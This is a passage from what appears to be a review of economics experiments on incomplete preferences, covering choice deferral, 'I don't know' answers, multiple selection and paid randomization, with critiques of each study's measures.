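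| Cause of deferral | A alone | A and B | A and the worse A | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indecisiveness | takes A | defers | takes A | takes C |
| Undesirable options | defers | defers | defers | takes C |
| Overload | takes A | takes the better one | takes A | defers |

If people defer because the options are undesirable, adding another option can end deferral but never start it, whereas if they defer because of overload, it can start deferral but never end it. Only an indecisive person may start deferring when B is added to A and stop when C is added as well. The menu with all three options is the most informative, because complexity may depend on more than the number of options. Comparing A with B could overload someone who easily compares A with a worse version of A, but adding C would not make the menu simpler, so overload would not explain why that person stopped deferring.

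In the CD experiment, more people waited when the good Aiwa was added to the Sony, which is evidence against the idea that people wait only because the options are undesirable. Fewer waited when the second player was the inferior Aiwa, so the number of players can't fully explain waiting either. The experiment didn't include a menu with a third player better than both, so its results can't distinguish indecisiveness from a more flexible kind of overload. None of the three models explains why people in Dhar's studies were more likely to buy when an inferior second option was available than when there was only one option.

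In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) had 308 subjects choose from 15 menus of lotteries, five times each, with the option to defer at a small expected cost. They made all the prizes amounts of money so that subjects would be unlikely to defer because they found the options undesirable. Subjects deferred infrequently, and mainly when no lottery was clearly better or when the lotteries were relatively complicated, so indecisiveness and overload both remain possible causes. The subjects' choices became more consistent with practice, even without feedback, but the rate of deferral stayed stable. It should have fallen if people had deferred mainly because they needed time to work out their tastes.

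### Forced and free choices among headsets

Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, compared forced and free choice directly, using real goods. They selected five headsets with similar prices but different strengths, such as a familiar brand or a wireless connection. Subjects at the University of St Andrews saw all 26 possible menus of two or more headsets. One group had to pick a headset from every menu, while the other could also answer "I'm not choosing now".

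At the end, the computer drew one menu for each subject, who then had to make a final choice from it. One subject in four won the chosen headset. In the first experiment, winners who had deferred at that menu lost £1 of a £7 payment, and winners who changed an earlier choice lost £4. In the second experiment, the payment was £8, and winners lost £0.50 if they had deferred and £6 if they changed an earlier choice.

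About a third of free-choice subjects, 54 of 154, deferred at least once, and they did so at about 12 menus on average. Costa-Gomes and colleagues looked only at the menus where people had picked a headset. They called someone consistent if she never chose x over y in one menu and y over x in another, either directly or through a chain of choices. 57% of forced-choice subjects were consistent, compared with 71% of free-choice subjects (p = 0.018). The difference was 14 points in both experiments, but it was significant only when they pooled the data. In a separate experiment with pairs of lotteries, they found no significant overall difference between forced and free choice.

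A personality questionnaire gave some support to the idea that indecision was responsible. Among the most indecisive third of subjects, 47% were consistent when forced to choose and 78% when free to defer. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 70% and 72%.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues also tested Gerasimou's dominant-choice model against utility maximization, this time counting the deferrals as data. One subject chose headset v from {v, w, y} and z from {z, w, y}, but deferred at {v, z} and at {v, w, y, z}. All four decisions fit an incomplete ranking in which v and z are both better than w and y but are not ranked against each other. For each model, they counted how many of a subject's decisions would have to change for the model to fit perfectly. The dominant-choice model required fewer changes for 81% of the subjects who deferred, and fitted 30% of them perfectly.

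This comparison favours the incomplete model. Utility maximization predicts no deferral, so every deferral counts as an error against it. The dominant-choice model is also far more flexible, because there are 120 ways to rank five headsets without ties but 4,231 if any pair may be left unranked. Eight subjects deferred at every menu or at all but one or two, and a ranking that leaves almost every pair unranked easily fits their choices. The perfect fits among people who deferred only sometimes are more impressive. Costa-Gomes and colleagues say that a good fit does not prove that anyone's preferences were incomplete.

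They also checked whether search or learning could explain deferral. Deferral did not depend noticeably on menu size or on how far the session had gone, which counts against overload and learning. In the first experiment, subjects could try the headsets before the final choice, so they might have deferred to get information. In the second they could not, and they deferred about as often, but the second experiment also halved the price of deferral and raised the charge for changing one's mind. Deferring would save a winner money if the probability that she would later want a different headset enough to pay for the change was above one in four in the first experiment, or one in twelve in the second. Someone who had a complete ranking but was still working it out might therefore defer.

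People may also have deferred to save effort. Only one menu counted, and only for one subject in four, so deferring at a given menu cost less than a penny on average. The first experiment also had menus with a single headset, where there was nothing to compare and deferring could only lose money. Even so, 58 people in the free-choice group deferred at one or more of these menus. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded them, which left 86, and report that their main results hold without this exclusion. The second experiment had no such menus, so there was no way to identify and exclude such people.

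### Why skipping hard comparisons raises coherence

The higher consistency of the free-choice group has a less interesting possible explanation: people who skip comparisons have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves.

Consider someone who ranks A above B and B above C, but makes mistakes. She picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and A over C 80% of the time, and each choice is independent of the others. If she has to choose from all three pairs, her choices can form a cycle in two ways:

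- A over B, B over C, C over A: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 7.2%
- B over A, A over C, C over B: 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 12.8%

So she produces a cycle 20% of the time. If she is allowed to skip the hard comparison between A and B, she makes only two choices, which can't form a cycle. Her measured coherence rises from 80% to 100%, even though her ranking and error rate haven't changed. Measured coherence can rise in the same way when a survey lets people report that they can't rank two options, or when a researcher lets a language model answer "equal".

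To correct for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues used a measure proposed by Reinhard Selten, which is the share of real subjects who are consistent minus the share of simulated random choosers who would be consistent on the same menus. In the example, random choosers avoid a cycle 75% of the time on three pairs and 100% of the time on two. The woman scores 80 − 75 = 5 points when she is forced to choose and 100 − 100 = 0 when she may defer, so she gets no credit for her perfect record.

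With the headsets, random choosers are almost never consistent across all 26 menus, so the forced-choice group's score stays at 57%. On the menus where the free-choice subjects made a choice, random choosers are consistent 9.8% of the time, and correcting for this lowers the free-choice group's score from 71% to 61%. The gap between the groups shrinks from 14 points to 4, which is less than the standard error of the difference, about 6 points. The large difference among indecisive subjects has not been corrected in this way, although indecisive people probably skipped more menus.

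Even the corrected figure may overstate how much the option to defer improves consistency. A random chooser finds every comparison equally hard, but people tend to skip the close ones, where they would have made the most mistakes. A fairer experiment would have the same people choose from every menu twice, once with the option to defer and once without, and would vary which round came first to separate the effect of forcing from that of practice. The researcher would then compare their consistency in the two rounds using only the menus where they had not deferred.

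## Experiments in which people report that they cannot rank two options

People put off choices for many reasons, so some experimenters have asked people directly whether they can rank the options. The woman with the two job offers could answer that she prefers A, that she prefers B, that the jobs are equally good, or that she doesn't know. To get subjects to answer carefully, economists usually draw one of each subject's answers at random at the end and give her the option she said she preferred. They can't do this if the answer they draw is "I don't know", because she hasn't named a preferred option.

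### Paying for "I don't know"

When a participant answers "I don't know", the experimenter could give her one of the two options at random, but she may prefer the random draw to either option. Suppose that one bet pays $10 if it rains tomorrow, another pays $10 if it stays dry, and she has no idea how likely rain is. A coin toss between the bets gives her an even chance of $10 whatever the odds of rain, so she may answer "I don't know" to get it. Nielsen and Rigotti point out that her answer could then reflect a preference for randomizing rather than incomplete preferences.

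Cohen, Jaffray and Said (1985, 1987) may have run the first experiments of this kind. Subjects compared a gamble with a list of sure amounts and could answer that they were indifferent or that they did not know. If they did not know, the experimenter chose for them. About 10% of subjects showed indecision. That figure could be too low if some subjects avoided saying they did not know because they disliked handing over the choice, or too high if some said it because they were glad not to have to choose.

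Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015), in *On Preference Imprecision*, also used a list of sure amounts, but their subjects always made the final choice themselves. A subject might prefer the gamble to any amount up to $8, prefer the money from $12 upwards, and report that she is not sure in between. The range from $8 to $12 is her imprecision interval. Subjects also had to mark a single amount at which they would switch from the gamble to the money, even if they were unsure, and the experimenters based payment on this switching point. The "not sure" answers did not affect payment, and *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021) calls the method only "partially incentivized".

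According to Nielsen and Rigotti, 87% of Cubitt and colleagues' subjects were unsure at least once. A high figure is unsurprising, because the amounts in the list rise in small steps, so almost everyone comes to the ones they find hardest to compare with the gamble. The interval of amounts over which a subject is unsure resembles the range of sweeteners that leaves the two jobs unranked. But people would also report an interval if they had an exact value for the gamble and knew it only roughly, or if they couldn't notice small differences in value.

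### Gambles on the word of the day

Nielsen and Rigotti wanted to reward careful answers without offering subjects a coin toss. They told subjects that an algorithm would use their answers to estimate which gambles they liked, then choose for them in a question they had not faced. The algorithm would ignore every comparison they answered with "I don't know". Kessler, Low and Sullivan had used a similar idea in 2019, when they asked employers to rate invented résumés and used the ratings to match the employers with real graduates.

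The gambles' payoffs depended on whether Merriam-Webster's word of the day, three days later, would be a verb. One reference gamble, written (9, 11), paid $9 if the word was not a verb and $11 if it was. The other was (14, 2). The 639 subjects, recruited online, compared each reference gamble with 25 gambles twice, once with a forced choice and once with four possible answers: the first gamble ranks higher, the second does, they rank "exactly the same", or "I don't know how I rank" them.

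Either imprecise beliefs or imprecise tastes can leave a subject unable to rank the two reference gambles. If she cares only about her average winnings, (14, 2) is better when the chance of a verb is below about 36%, and (9, 11) is better above that. She can't rank them if she considers every chance from 30% to 40% reasonable. Now suppose she is certain that the chance is one in three. A risk-neutral person would prefer (14, 2), which averages $10, to (9, 11), which averages $9.67. But a moderately risk-averse person with logarithmic utility would prefer (9, 11), because she values it like a sure payment of $9.62 and (14, 2) like one of $7.32. If both attitudes to risk seem reasonable to the subject, she again can't rank the gambles.

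Thirty-nine percent of subjects answered "I don't know" at least once, but they gave this answer in only about 3% of all comparisons. Those who used it did so an average of 3.3 times in 50 comparisons, and nobody used it more than 17 times. "Exactly the same" was a little more common, at 4.5%. That is odd if people report their preferences accurately, because exact ties should be rarer than pairs they cannot rank.

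Subjects used the two answers differently. When they compared a reference gamble with itself, 93% answered "the same" and under 1% answered "I don't know". They tended to answer "the same" when the gambles had similar payoffs and "I don't know" when the payoffs were far apart. "I don't know" answers also took slightly longer. In comparisons with (14, 2), the payoffs were on average about $6 apart when subjects answered "the same" and $9 apart when they answered "I don't know".

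Nielsen and Rigotti also checked the answers against theory. If a subject can't rank a gamble against the reference, she should not prefer the reference to anything that pays more than that gamble. Of the strict answers about such better-paying gambles, 87% favored the gamble. Of those about gambles that paid less, 78% favored the reference. The figures were 89% and 79% when subjects had called the original gamble and the reference "exactly the same", so the check does not distinguish being unable to rank two options from being indifferent between them. Only the sweetener test would do that, by showing whether a better-paying gamble can stay unranked. This check leaves out those cases because it counts only strict answers.

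In a further experiment with 200 people, the share who answered "I don't know" at least once rose to 76%. Some of the new comparisons hid part of the payoffs. When subjects compared (14, x) with (14, y), knowing only that x and y were two different amounts between $0 and $20, 36% answered "I don't know". About half gave that answer when the payoffs were formulas such as 6 + 5x − 2(y + 1). Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that people are willing to say they don't know when they can't compare two gambles, and suggest that complicated choices produce more incompleteness.

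The first conclusion is sound, but the second doesn't follow. Anyone who prefers more money to less could rank (14, x) against (14, y) as soon as she learned x and y. She lacked information, but her preferences could still have been complete. So the 76% shows that people also say "I don't know" for a reason other than incomplete preferences, which makes the original 39% harder to interpret.

### Whether the gaps lie in tastes or in beliefs

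After the comparisons, each subject stated how likely she thought a verb was and whether she was certain of her estimate. Of the subjects, 47% were not certain. Among these, 43% had answered "I don't know" in the comparisons, compared with 36% of the certain subjects (p = 0.075), and subjects with wider ranges of belief were no more likely to give that answer. If gaps in preferences came mainly from imprecise beliefs, the uncertain subjects should have given it much more often than the certain ones.

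Nielsen and Rigotti then repeated the experiment with about 300 new subjects and replaced the dictionary with a card draw with known odds, either one in three or one in two. Only 11% were now unsure of the probability, but 37% still answered "I don't know" at least once, almost the same as the 39% in the first experiment. This is better evidence than the comparison between certain and uncertain subjects, because the experimenters changed people's beliefs instead of relying on their descriptions of them.

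The results for single comparisons are less uniform. Among people who put the odds near one in three, those with uncertain beliefs answered "I don't know" in 2.9% of comparisons and those with known odds in 3.1%. Among people who put the odds near one half, the rates were 3.0% and 2.0%, a significant difference (p = 0.0066). The paper calls the effect of beliefs small, which is true in percentage points, but known odds reduced "I don't know" answers in the second group by a third.

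They attribute what remains to imprecise tastes, in this case an unsettled attitude to risk. They infer this by ruling out imprecise beliefs, but other explanations are possible. Even when the odds are known, a subject may find the arithmetic tiresome, or may have a settled attitude to risk and not see at once which gamble fits it.

### Whether it paid to be honest

A payment scheme is incentive compatible if subjects can never do better by misreporting their preferences. Nielsen and Rigotti used two algorithms and admit that neither fully meets this standard.

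The first algorithm fitted a standard utility function, with one number for risk aversion, to a subject's answers and used it to choose between (14, 2) and (9, 5) for her. This can go wrong for anyone whose preferences don't fit that function, and it imposes a complete ranking on the question that decides her payment. The second algorithm avoided both problems. It started with a "better" set of ten random gambles. Whenever a subject preferred a gamble to the reference, the program improved that gamble slightly, usually by $1 in each case, and swapped it for another in the set. At the end, she had an even chance of receiving the reference gamble or a random member of the set.

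The authors note that someone who believed that the set started with very good gambles would not want to replace them. They call this belief inaccurate, but even a subject who doesn't hold it can earn less by answering honestly. Suppose a subject cares only about average winnings and thinks a verb is 50% likely. She prefers (7, 10), which averages $8.50, to (14, 2), which averages $8. If she reports this preference, (8, 11), which averages $9.50, replaces a random gamble in the set. If all payoffs from $0 to $20 are equally likely at the start, the gamble it replaces averages $10. Answering "I don't know" would have left the set unchanged and earned her more on average.

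Few subjects can have worked this out, because only 27% clicked to read how the algorithm worked. "I don't know" made up 2.6% of answers under one algorithm and 2.7% under the other. When the experimenters showed everyone in another group the details of the first algorithm, 31% answered "I don't know" at least once, compared with 41% of those who could choose whether to read them (p = 0.071). Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that the method works in practice if not in theory. People were probably not gaming the payments. But if two very different payment rules made no difference to the answers, the payments may also have done little to make people answer carefully.

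The best evidence that subjects answered carefully is that they recognised identical gambles. Their explanations also matched their answers. Of those who never answered "I don't know", 91% said that they always preferred one gamble. Of those who gave that answer at least once, 75% said that they did not know which gamble they preferred. However, they could equally have said this because they had no preference or because they had not yet worked out what it was.

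### When people reverse a stated preference

Subjects also faced the same comparisons as forced choices. When they had stated a strict preference in the round with four answers, they chose the gamble they had ranked lower 14% of the time, and 95% of subjects did so at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals indirectly reveal gaps in their preferences that people are unaware of. If so, 98% of subjects have incomplete preferences, counting both those who reversed themselves and those who said "I don't know".

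The 95% figure is less striking than it sounds, because a typical subject stated about 45 strict preferences. Even if she had a complete ranking, an independent 6.5% chance of reversing each preference would give a 95% probability of at least one reversal. The average reversal rate was higher, at 14%, but a person who makes mistakes in 7.6% of her answers will contradict herself about that often when she answers every question twice. Mistakes at that rate are plausible, since subjects failed to state a preference for the better gamble in 11% of cases where one gamble paid more than the other whatever the word.

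Davidson and Marschak warned in 1959 that if a researcher counts every inconsistent choice as indifference, indifference will probably become "all-pervasive" (quoted in *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis*, 2024). The same goes for incompleteness, and a test that finds it in 98% of people can hardly distinguish those who have it from those who don't.

Nielsen and Rigotti have a better argument. The comparisons in which many people reversed themselves were also the ones in which many people answered "I don't know", with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two reference gambles. Evidently both responses are more common when the comparison is harder. But a random utility model also predicts this. When two gambles are close in value to someone with a complete ranking, a little noise is enough to reverse her choice, and she may also be unsure which she prefers.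 Nielsen and Rigotti accept that they can't tell this explanation apart from incomplete preferences.

Forced choice also produced more violations of transitivity. They made up 4.0% of forced choices, compared with 1.7% of strict preferences in the other round, or 3.3% counting violations that involve indifference. Some of this gap may be because people skipped the hard comparisons, as in the headset experiment.

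The authors say that incompleteness and indifference can explain about a third of the violations of transitivity under forced choice. In 29% of the violations, the subject had answered one of the comparisons with "exactly the same" or "I don't know" when she was free to. The same was true in 22% of the cases in which her choices were transitive. These answers are therefore somewhat more common where people contradict themselves, but most of the 29% would be there even if indifference and incompleteness had nothing to do with the contradictions.

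### Selecting more than one option

In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2026) let subjects select several options from a menu. He inferred from the whole pattern of selections which options they ranked equally and which they could not rank, without asking them to describe their preferences.

The options were six pairs of gift cards, each pair worth £20, for shops and cafés near the University of St Andrews. Each subject saw 50 menus of two to four pairs and could select as many pairs as she liked from each menu. At the end, the experimenter drew one of her menus for payment. If the subject had selected only some of the pairs on that menu, she had to choose one pair from it. She received that pair plus £2.40 if she had selected it earlier, or plus £1.20 if she had not. If she had selected every pair, she received one at random plus £2.40. Half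 the subjects could also defer, which cost them less than changing their minds.

A computer then searched for the ranking that came closest to explaining each subject's 50 decisions, under three different rules for how she chose:

- *Utility maximization*: she has a complete ranking and selects her best option, or all of them if several tie.
- *Undominated choice*: her ranking may have gaps, and she selects every option that nothing else on the menu beats.
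- *Dominant choice*: as with the headsets, her ranking may have gaps, and she defers unless some option is at least as good as all the others.

Under dominant choice, a participant selects both options when they are equal and defers when she can't rank them, so the experimenter can easily tell ties from gaps. Under undominated choice, she selects both in either case, so the experimenter has to use the sweetener test on other menus. The experimenter doesn't have to design a sweetener, because some of the other gift cards may serve as one.

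One of the three rules explained about 55% of subjects well. The best explanation was utility maximization for 33% of all subjects and one of the two rules with gaps for 22%. The figures were nearly the same in the earlier draft, *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab*, where almost two thirds of the people with incomplete rankings (about one subject in seven) had both ties and gaps that the method could tell apart.

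The 22% depends on how many mistakes the researcher allows. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) tested only utility maximization, using 138 subjects who could not defer. He accepted a ranking as a good approximation if it explained at least 35 of the 50 decisions, and 72% of subjects had such a ranking. Most of these rankings contained at least one tie. Rules that allow gaps in the ranking also have many more possible rankings, as they did with the headsets, so they can fit a noisy subject more easily.

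Another difficulty is that the payments do not penalise selecting an inferior pair unless the person selects every pair. Gerasimou argues that they encourage people to select only their favourites, because anyone who selects everything risks getting something worse at random. But on a menu of four, someone with a clear favourite can select three and still take the favourite at the end with the full £2.40. An indifferent person also loses nothing by selecting just one.

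The 138 subjects selected both options from 16.2% of menus of two, but more than one option from 53.8% of menus of three. Someone who follows either utility maximization or undominated choice without mistakes, and who selects two options from a menu of three, must also select both when they appear alone. Each menu of three contains three pairs, and every pair appears in equally many menus of three, so the share for threes can be at most three times the share for twos, or 48.7%. The actual share is higher, so ties and gaps in preferences can't account for all the multiple selections. Mistakes may explain the rest, or people may have selected extra options as a precaution when doing so did not trigger a random draw.

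Elias Bouacida had earlier used a different payment. As Gerasimou describes it, subjects chose among small tasks that required real effort, earned a fixed bonus for every additional task they selected, and then received one of the selected tasks at random. The bonus solves a problem with the gift cards by giving an indifferent person a reason to select both options, but it also gives people a reason to add slightly worse options. If a second task is worth 10 pence less to someone than her favourite, selecting both costs her 5 pence on average, so any bonus above 5 pence makes it worthwhile. A smaller bonus reduces this error, but removing the bonus would also remove the indifferent person's reason to select both.

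The method is less suited to finding gaps in preferences. Suppose the woman with the job offers could select both jobs, receive one by a coin toss and get a small bonus. Whatever weight she puts on pay, the toss is worth 50 points to her on average, plus the bonus. Job A is worth 46 points if that weight is 0.3 and 54 if it is 0.7. Unless the bonus exceeds 4 points, she can't rank the toss against job A, so her incomplete preferences don't determine whether she will select both jobs. If she does, it may be because she likes tossing coins. Bouacida's experiment also had no penalty for inconsistent choices, unlike the gift-card experiment.

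### What the rates have in common

| Experiment | What counts as a gap | Share of subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen, Jaffray and Said | "I do not know", after which the experimenter chooses | about 10% |
| Gift cards | a ranking with gaps gives the best fit | 22% |
| Word of the day | "I don't know" in at least one comparison | 39% |
| Word of the day, with hidden or complicated payoffs | the same | 76% |
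| Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer | "not sure" in at least one row of a price list | 87% |

Nielsen and Rigotti consider their 39% to be in line with other estimates, and it is close to the third or so of subjects who deferred in the headset experiment. But the agreement may be a coincidence, because most of these experiments count anybody who gave the answer even once, so the share depends on how many questions people faced. If every subject had the same 2.7% chance of not knowing in each comparison, 24% would say so at least once in 10 comparisons and 73% in 48. Only 39% did so in the word-of-the-day experiment, so the answers came disproportionately from certain people.

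A rate per comparison depends on which questions the experimenter asks, though it doesn't grow with the number of questions. Nielsen and Rigotti chose many of their gambles because people with ordinary attitudes to risk might disagree about them, and added others that almost anyone could rank. Their 3% figure would have been higher without the easy gambles, and the 87% for price lists would presumably fall if the lists skipped the amounts closest to what each gamble is worth.

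## Choosing at random and paying for it

When an experimenter responds to "I don't know" by giving the subject one of the options at random, the subject may have said it because she wanted the random draw. Some economists use randomization as a method, openly letting people leave a choice to chance and sometimes charging them for it. They call it deliberate randomization when someone knowingly leaves a choice to chance, or varies her answer on purpose when a question is repeated.

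### What a coin toss is worth

Expected utility values a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. If the woman with the two job offers values job A at 52 points and job B at 48, a fair coin toss between them is worth 50 to her, so she should just take A. A toss that gives her A with probability p is worth

p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(B),

which is never more than the larger of u(A) and u(B). If she is indifferent, she might accept a free toss, but she would not pay a cent for it. Anyone who pays therefore violates expected utility.

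Someone who pays to choose between two options at random could still have a complete ranking. Agranov and Ortoleva (2023), in *Ranges of Randomization*, give an example from rank-dependent utility, a theory in which people distort probabilities. Suppose she values money at face value, but treats a 25% chance as 30%, a 50% chance as 33⅓% and a 75% chance as 50%. An even chance of $9 is then worth $3 to her, the same as $3 in cash. A coin toss between the bet and the cash gives her a 75% chance of at least $3 and a 25% chance of $6 more. She values the first part at $1.50 and the second at $1.80, so the toss is worth $3.30 to her and she would pay up to 30 cents for it. Economists call preferences like these convex, meaning that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either.

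Incomplete preferences alone do not imply that anyone will pay to choose at random. The woman described earlier, who finds every weight on pay from 0.3 to 0.7 reasonable, can't rank the toss against job A. To predict that she will pay for the toss, a theorist has to add a rule for how she chooses between options she can't rank. One such rule, maxmin, values each option at its least favourable weight. A and B are then worth 46 each and the toss is worth 50 at any weight, so she would pay up to 4 points for it. But maxmin gives every option a number, which makes her choices complete. An observer could not distinguish her from someone who has a complete ranking and likes mixtures.

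Paying for a toss thus rules out indifference but leaves several other explanations, which differ in what else they predict.

| Why she leaves the choice to chance | What she should also do |
|---|---|
| Noise from passing moods | change her answer when a question returns much later, but not when it comes three times in a row |
| A convex taste for mixtures | keep her chosen mixture when she can swap it for one of the original options |
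| Hedging against unknown odds | stop mixing when she knows the odds |
| Fear of regret | stop mixing when both options have certain outcomes |
| Avoiding responsibility | let someone else set the odds, or skip the question |
| Incompleteness | go on mixing after a small improvement to one option, whether or not she would pay to mix |

### The same question three times in a row

Agranov and Ortoleva tested the first prediction in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015; published in a journal in 2017). Their subjects chose between pairs of lotteries. In one part of the experiment, each question came up three times, far apart and without warning. In another, each question came up three times in a row, and subjects knew this from the instructions. Only one randomly drawn answer counted for payment, so a subject who picked the first lottery twice and the second once in effect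 gave herself a two-thirds chance of the first.

Agranov and Ortoleva found that 71% of subjects varied their answers when the same question was asked three times in a row, compared with 90% when the repetitions were far apart. They also found that 61% did both, 23% varied only their distant answers, and 6% never varied. Changes in mood or information should not make answers vary within three consecutive questions. Misjudging which lottery is better should not either, because someone who saw a reason to think further would have done so before the first answer.

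Subjects varied their answers almost exclusively on pairs where neither lottery was clearly better. These were not always the pairs closest in expected utility, and differences in expected utility explained little of the variation, which is evidence against simple noise as the explanation. In the final questionnaire, nearly everyone who had varied consecutive answers acknowledged it, and 79% said they did so deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify.

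Varying an answer costs nothing, however, so an indifferent person might do it too. For some questions, subjects could instead pay a small fee for a simulated coin toss between the two lotteries. Only 29% ever did, most of them more than once. This is the experiment's firmest evidence of deliberate randomization, because an indifferent person would not pay. The figure may be too low, though, since people who can randomize for free by varying their answers have little reason to pay for a coin toss.

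The pattern also appears with larger stakes and in choices that don't involve lotteries. When Agranov and Ortoleva asked one of the questions with prizes ten times as large, half of the subjects still varied their answers. In separate experiments, 34% did so when choosing between payments at different dates and 42% when choosing how to divide money among participants. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) replicated the basic result in *Beyond Noise* and found that task difficulty could not explain it. People randomized more when salient features of the lotteries, such as their chances of extreme outcomes, conflicted.

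The argument against noise depends on a subject's mood lasting from one repetition of a question to the next. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that a random utility model would fit their data if her preferences changed at random with every question, even when she knew the question was a repeat. It's hard to see what would cause such changes, but the repetitions alone can't rule them out.

### How large an improvement ends the mixing

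In *Ranges of Randomization*, subjects compared a 50% chance of $20 with a list of sure amounts from $0 to $20. In each row, they chose the probability of receiving the gamble rather than the sure amount, in steps of 10%. Someone who maximizes expected utility should randomize in at most one row, because she can be indifferent between the gamble and only one of the sure amounts.

Of the 148 students whom Agranov and Ortoleva analysed, 72% mixed in more than one row, on average from $5.30 to $11.90. Some of these mixtures heavily favoured one option, but 53% of the students gave both options at least a 40% chance in more than one row, on average from $8.30 to $10.90. Only 21% had no range in any of the experiment's three lists.

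A range of this kind resembles the outcome of a sweetener test, because each row raises the cash slightly. Someone who was indifferent at $8 should take $8.50, but the average subject with a range was still mixing after the cash had risen by $6.60. Unlike the "not sure" answers in Cubitt and colleagues' price lists, these choices determined what people received.

The resemblance is incomplete because the small-improvement argument requires that the subject has no preference between the improved option and its rival, and choosing a mixture of the two doesn't establish that. The person in the rank-dependent example prefers a coin toss to both the $9 bet and the cash whenever the cash is between $1.50 and about $3.37. She has this range even though her ranking is complete, so the width of a range isn't enough to show incomplete preferences.

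Agranov and Ortoleva give two reasons why complete preferences would have to be unusual to fit their data. First, people generally dislike lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries, so a taste for mixtures would have to be strong enough to overcome that dislike. Second, 73% of the students with a range were still mixing at sure amounts above $10. Those amounts are safer than the lottery and worth more on average, so nobody who is averse to risk should mix, yet forced choices from ordinary price lists were typically risk-averse. Agranov and Ortoleva suggest that people consider several attitudes to risk and settle on a cautious one when they must choose. They accept that a sufficiently general convex preference could also explain the ranges.

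Carelessness is a less likely explanation. Among students with a range in this list, 85% never raised the probability of the lottery as the cash improved. Independent errors in each row would have made that probability go up and down irregularly.

### Regret, responsibility and unfair offers

People might also toss a coin to avoid blame. Someone who turns down $8, takes the lottery and wins nothing will regret her decision, but she may feel less responsible if she made it by tossing a coin.

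Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2018), in *Flipping a coin*, looked for random choice outside the laboratory, in data from Germany's university admissions clearinghouse. Applicants had to submit several rankings of universities at the same time, though only one would matter. Submitting different rankings therefore works like a coin toss. A significant fraction of applicants did so even when they had no strategic reason to, which substantially affected who was admitted where. In related experiments, between 15% and 53% of participants chose lotteries between allocations over the allocations themselves.

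The admissions data show that people may randomize when the stakes are high, but not why. Applicants paid no fee for inconsistent rankings, so they may have been indifferent between the universities or made mistakes. In an earlier version of their paper, Dwenger and colleagues (2014) attributed the pattern to an aversion to responsibility. According to Agranov and Ortoleva, however, questionnaire answers in the 2018 version supported that kind of motive for only a small group, and most suggested incomplete preferences.

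Ong and Qiu (2023), in *Paying for randomization and indecisiveness*, designed an experiment in which regret should play no part. One person proposes how to split €20. If the receiver accepts, the money is split that way, and if she rejects, both get nothing. She knows both outcomes in advance, so she can't discover later that the other answer would have turned out better than she expected. Receivers first answered yes or no to every possible offer. Then they could set a probability of accepting each one. Finally, they stated how much they would pay, up to €2, to use these probabilities instead of their yes or no for one randomly drawn offer.

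Of the 96 receivers, 83 mixed at two or more offers. Of the 47 who had mixed at the randomly drawn unequal offer, 31 were willing to pay for the mixture, compared with 4 of the 49 who had not mixed at that offer. The median price was €0.80 among the ten receivers who had set a probability between 40% and 60%, and lower among those who leaned clearly towards accepting or rejecting.

Ong and Qiu explain this with two conflicting motives and the maxmin rule, which values each option by its lowest score under any motive. Suppose one motive values acceptance at 5 and rejection at 0, and the other does the reverse. Accepting and rejecting are then each worth 0, but a coin flip between them is worth 2.5, so the receiver is willing to pay for the coin flip. The explanation predicts that receivers will pay most when the two motives are evenly balanced, and they did.

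The prices are good evidence against indifference. They also count against rank-dependent utility, because under that theory the value of a mixture of two certain outcomes lies between their values, however the receiver distorts the probability. But a receiver with a complete ranking could still prefer a mixture to either certain outcome. If she accepts an offer of €5 with a probability of 60%, the proposer expects €9 instead of €15, so she can punish an unfair offer less severely than by rejecting it. She may also prefer not to be the one who decides that a stranger gets nothing.

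### Known and unknown odds

People have another reason to randomize when they don't know the odds, because a coin toss can hedge between options, as it does between the bets on rain and dry weather.

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, used a choice in which the hedge is weaker. One urn contained 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. The other had a known composition, which went from all red to all black in steps of five balls over 21 rows. Drawing a ball of the subject's chosen colour won €15. In each row, the subject could pick an urn or state that she was indifferent, in which case a fair random device picked one.

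Suppose she thinks anywhere from 38 to 62 balls in the unknown urn may have her colour. If she has Bewley's incomplete preferences, she prefers one urn only if it is better under every probability she considers reasonable. She then can't rank the urns when the known urn has 40, 45, 50, 55 or 60 winning balls, so she may choose the random device up to five times. If she instead values the unknown urn as if it had 38 winning balls, its worst case, she has a definite preference in every row. Cettolin and Riedl show that any model that reduces the unknown urn to a single value predicts at most one use of the device, unless the person treats different known odds as the same. About half of their subjects used it more than once.

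They then tested the obvious alternative explanations. To see whether people were insensitive to changes in known odds, they had each subject value 33 lotteries and estimated how she distorted probabilities. Subjects did distort them, but too little to explain the repeated choices. Next, they replaced the unknown urn with a safe payment. If the repeated choices came from mistakes, or from indifference so coarse that small improvements go unnoticed, they should have appeared here too, but hardly anyone used the device more than once. In a third experiment, they raised the prize on the unknown urn, and the answers changed largely as the theory of multiple probabilities predicts. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), concludes that about half of the subjects fit "variational Bewley preferences", a more general form of Bewley's model.

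The test with the safe payment is less conclusive than it looks, because Agranov and Ortoleva's students randomized at many different amounts in a similar task. Agranov and Ortoleva suspect that the phrase "I am indifferent" discouraged people from using the device, or that people wanted odds other than even ones. The wording was the same for the unknown urn, so the contrast between the two experiments still shows that unknown odds matter. But if the phrase deterred people with unsettled attitudes to risk, it may also have deterred people with coarse indifference.

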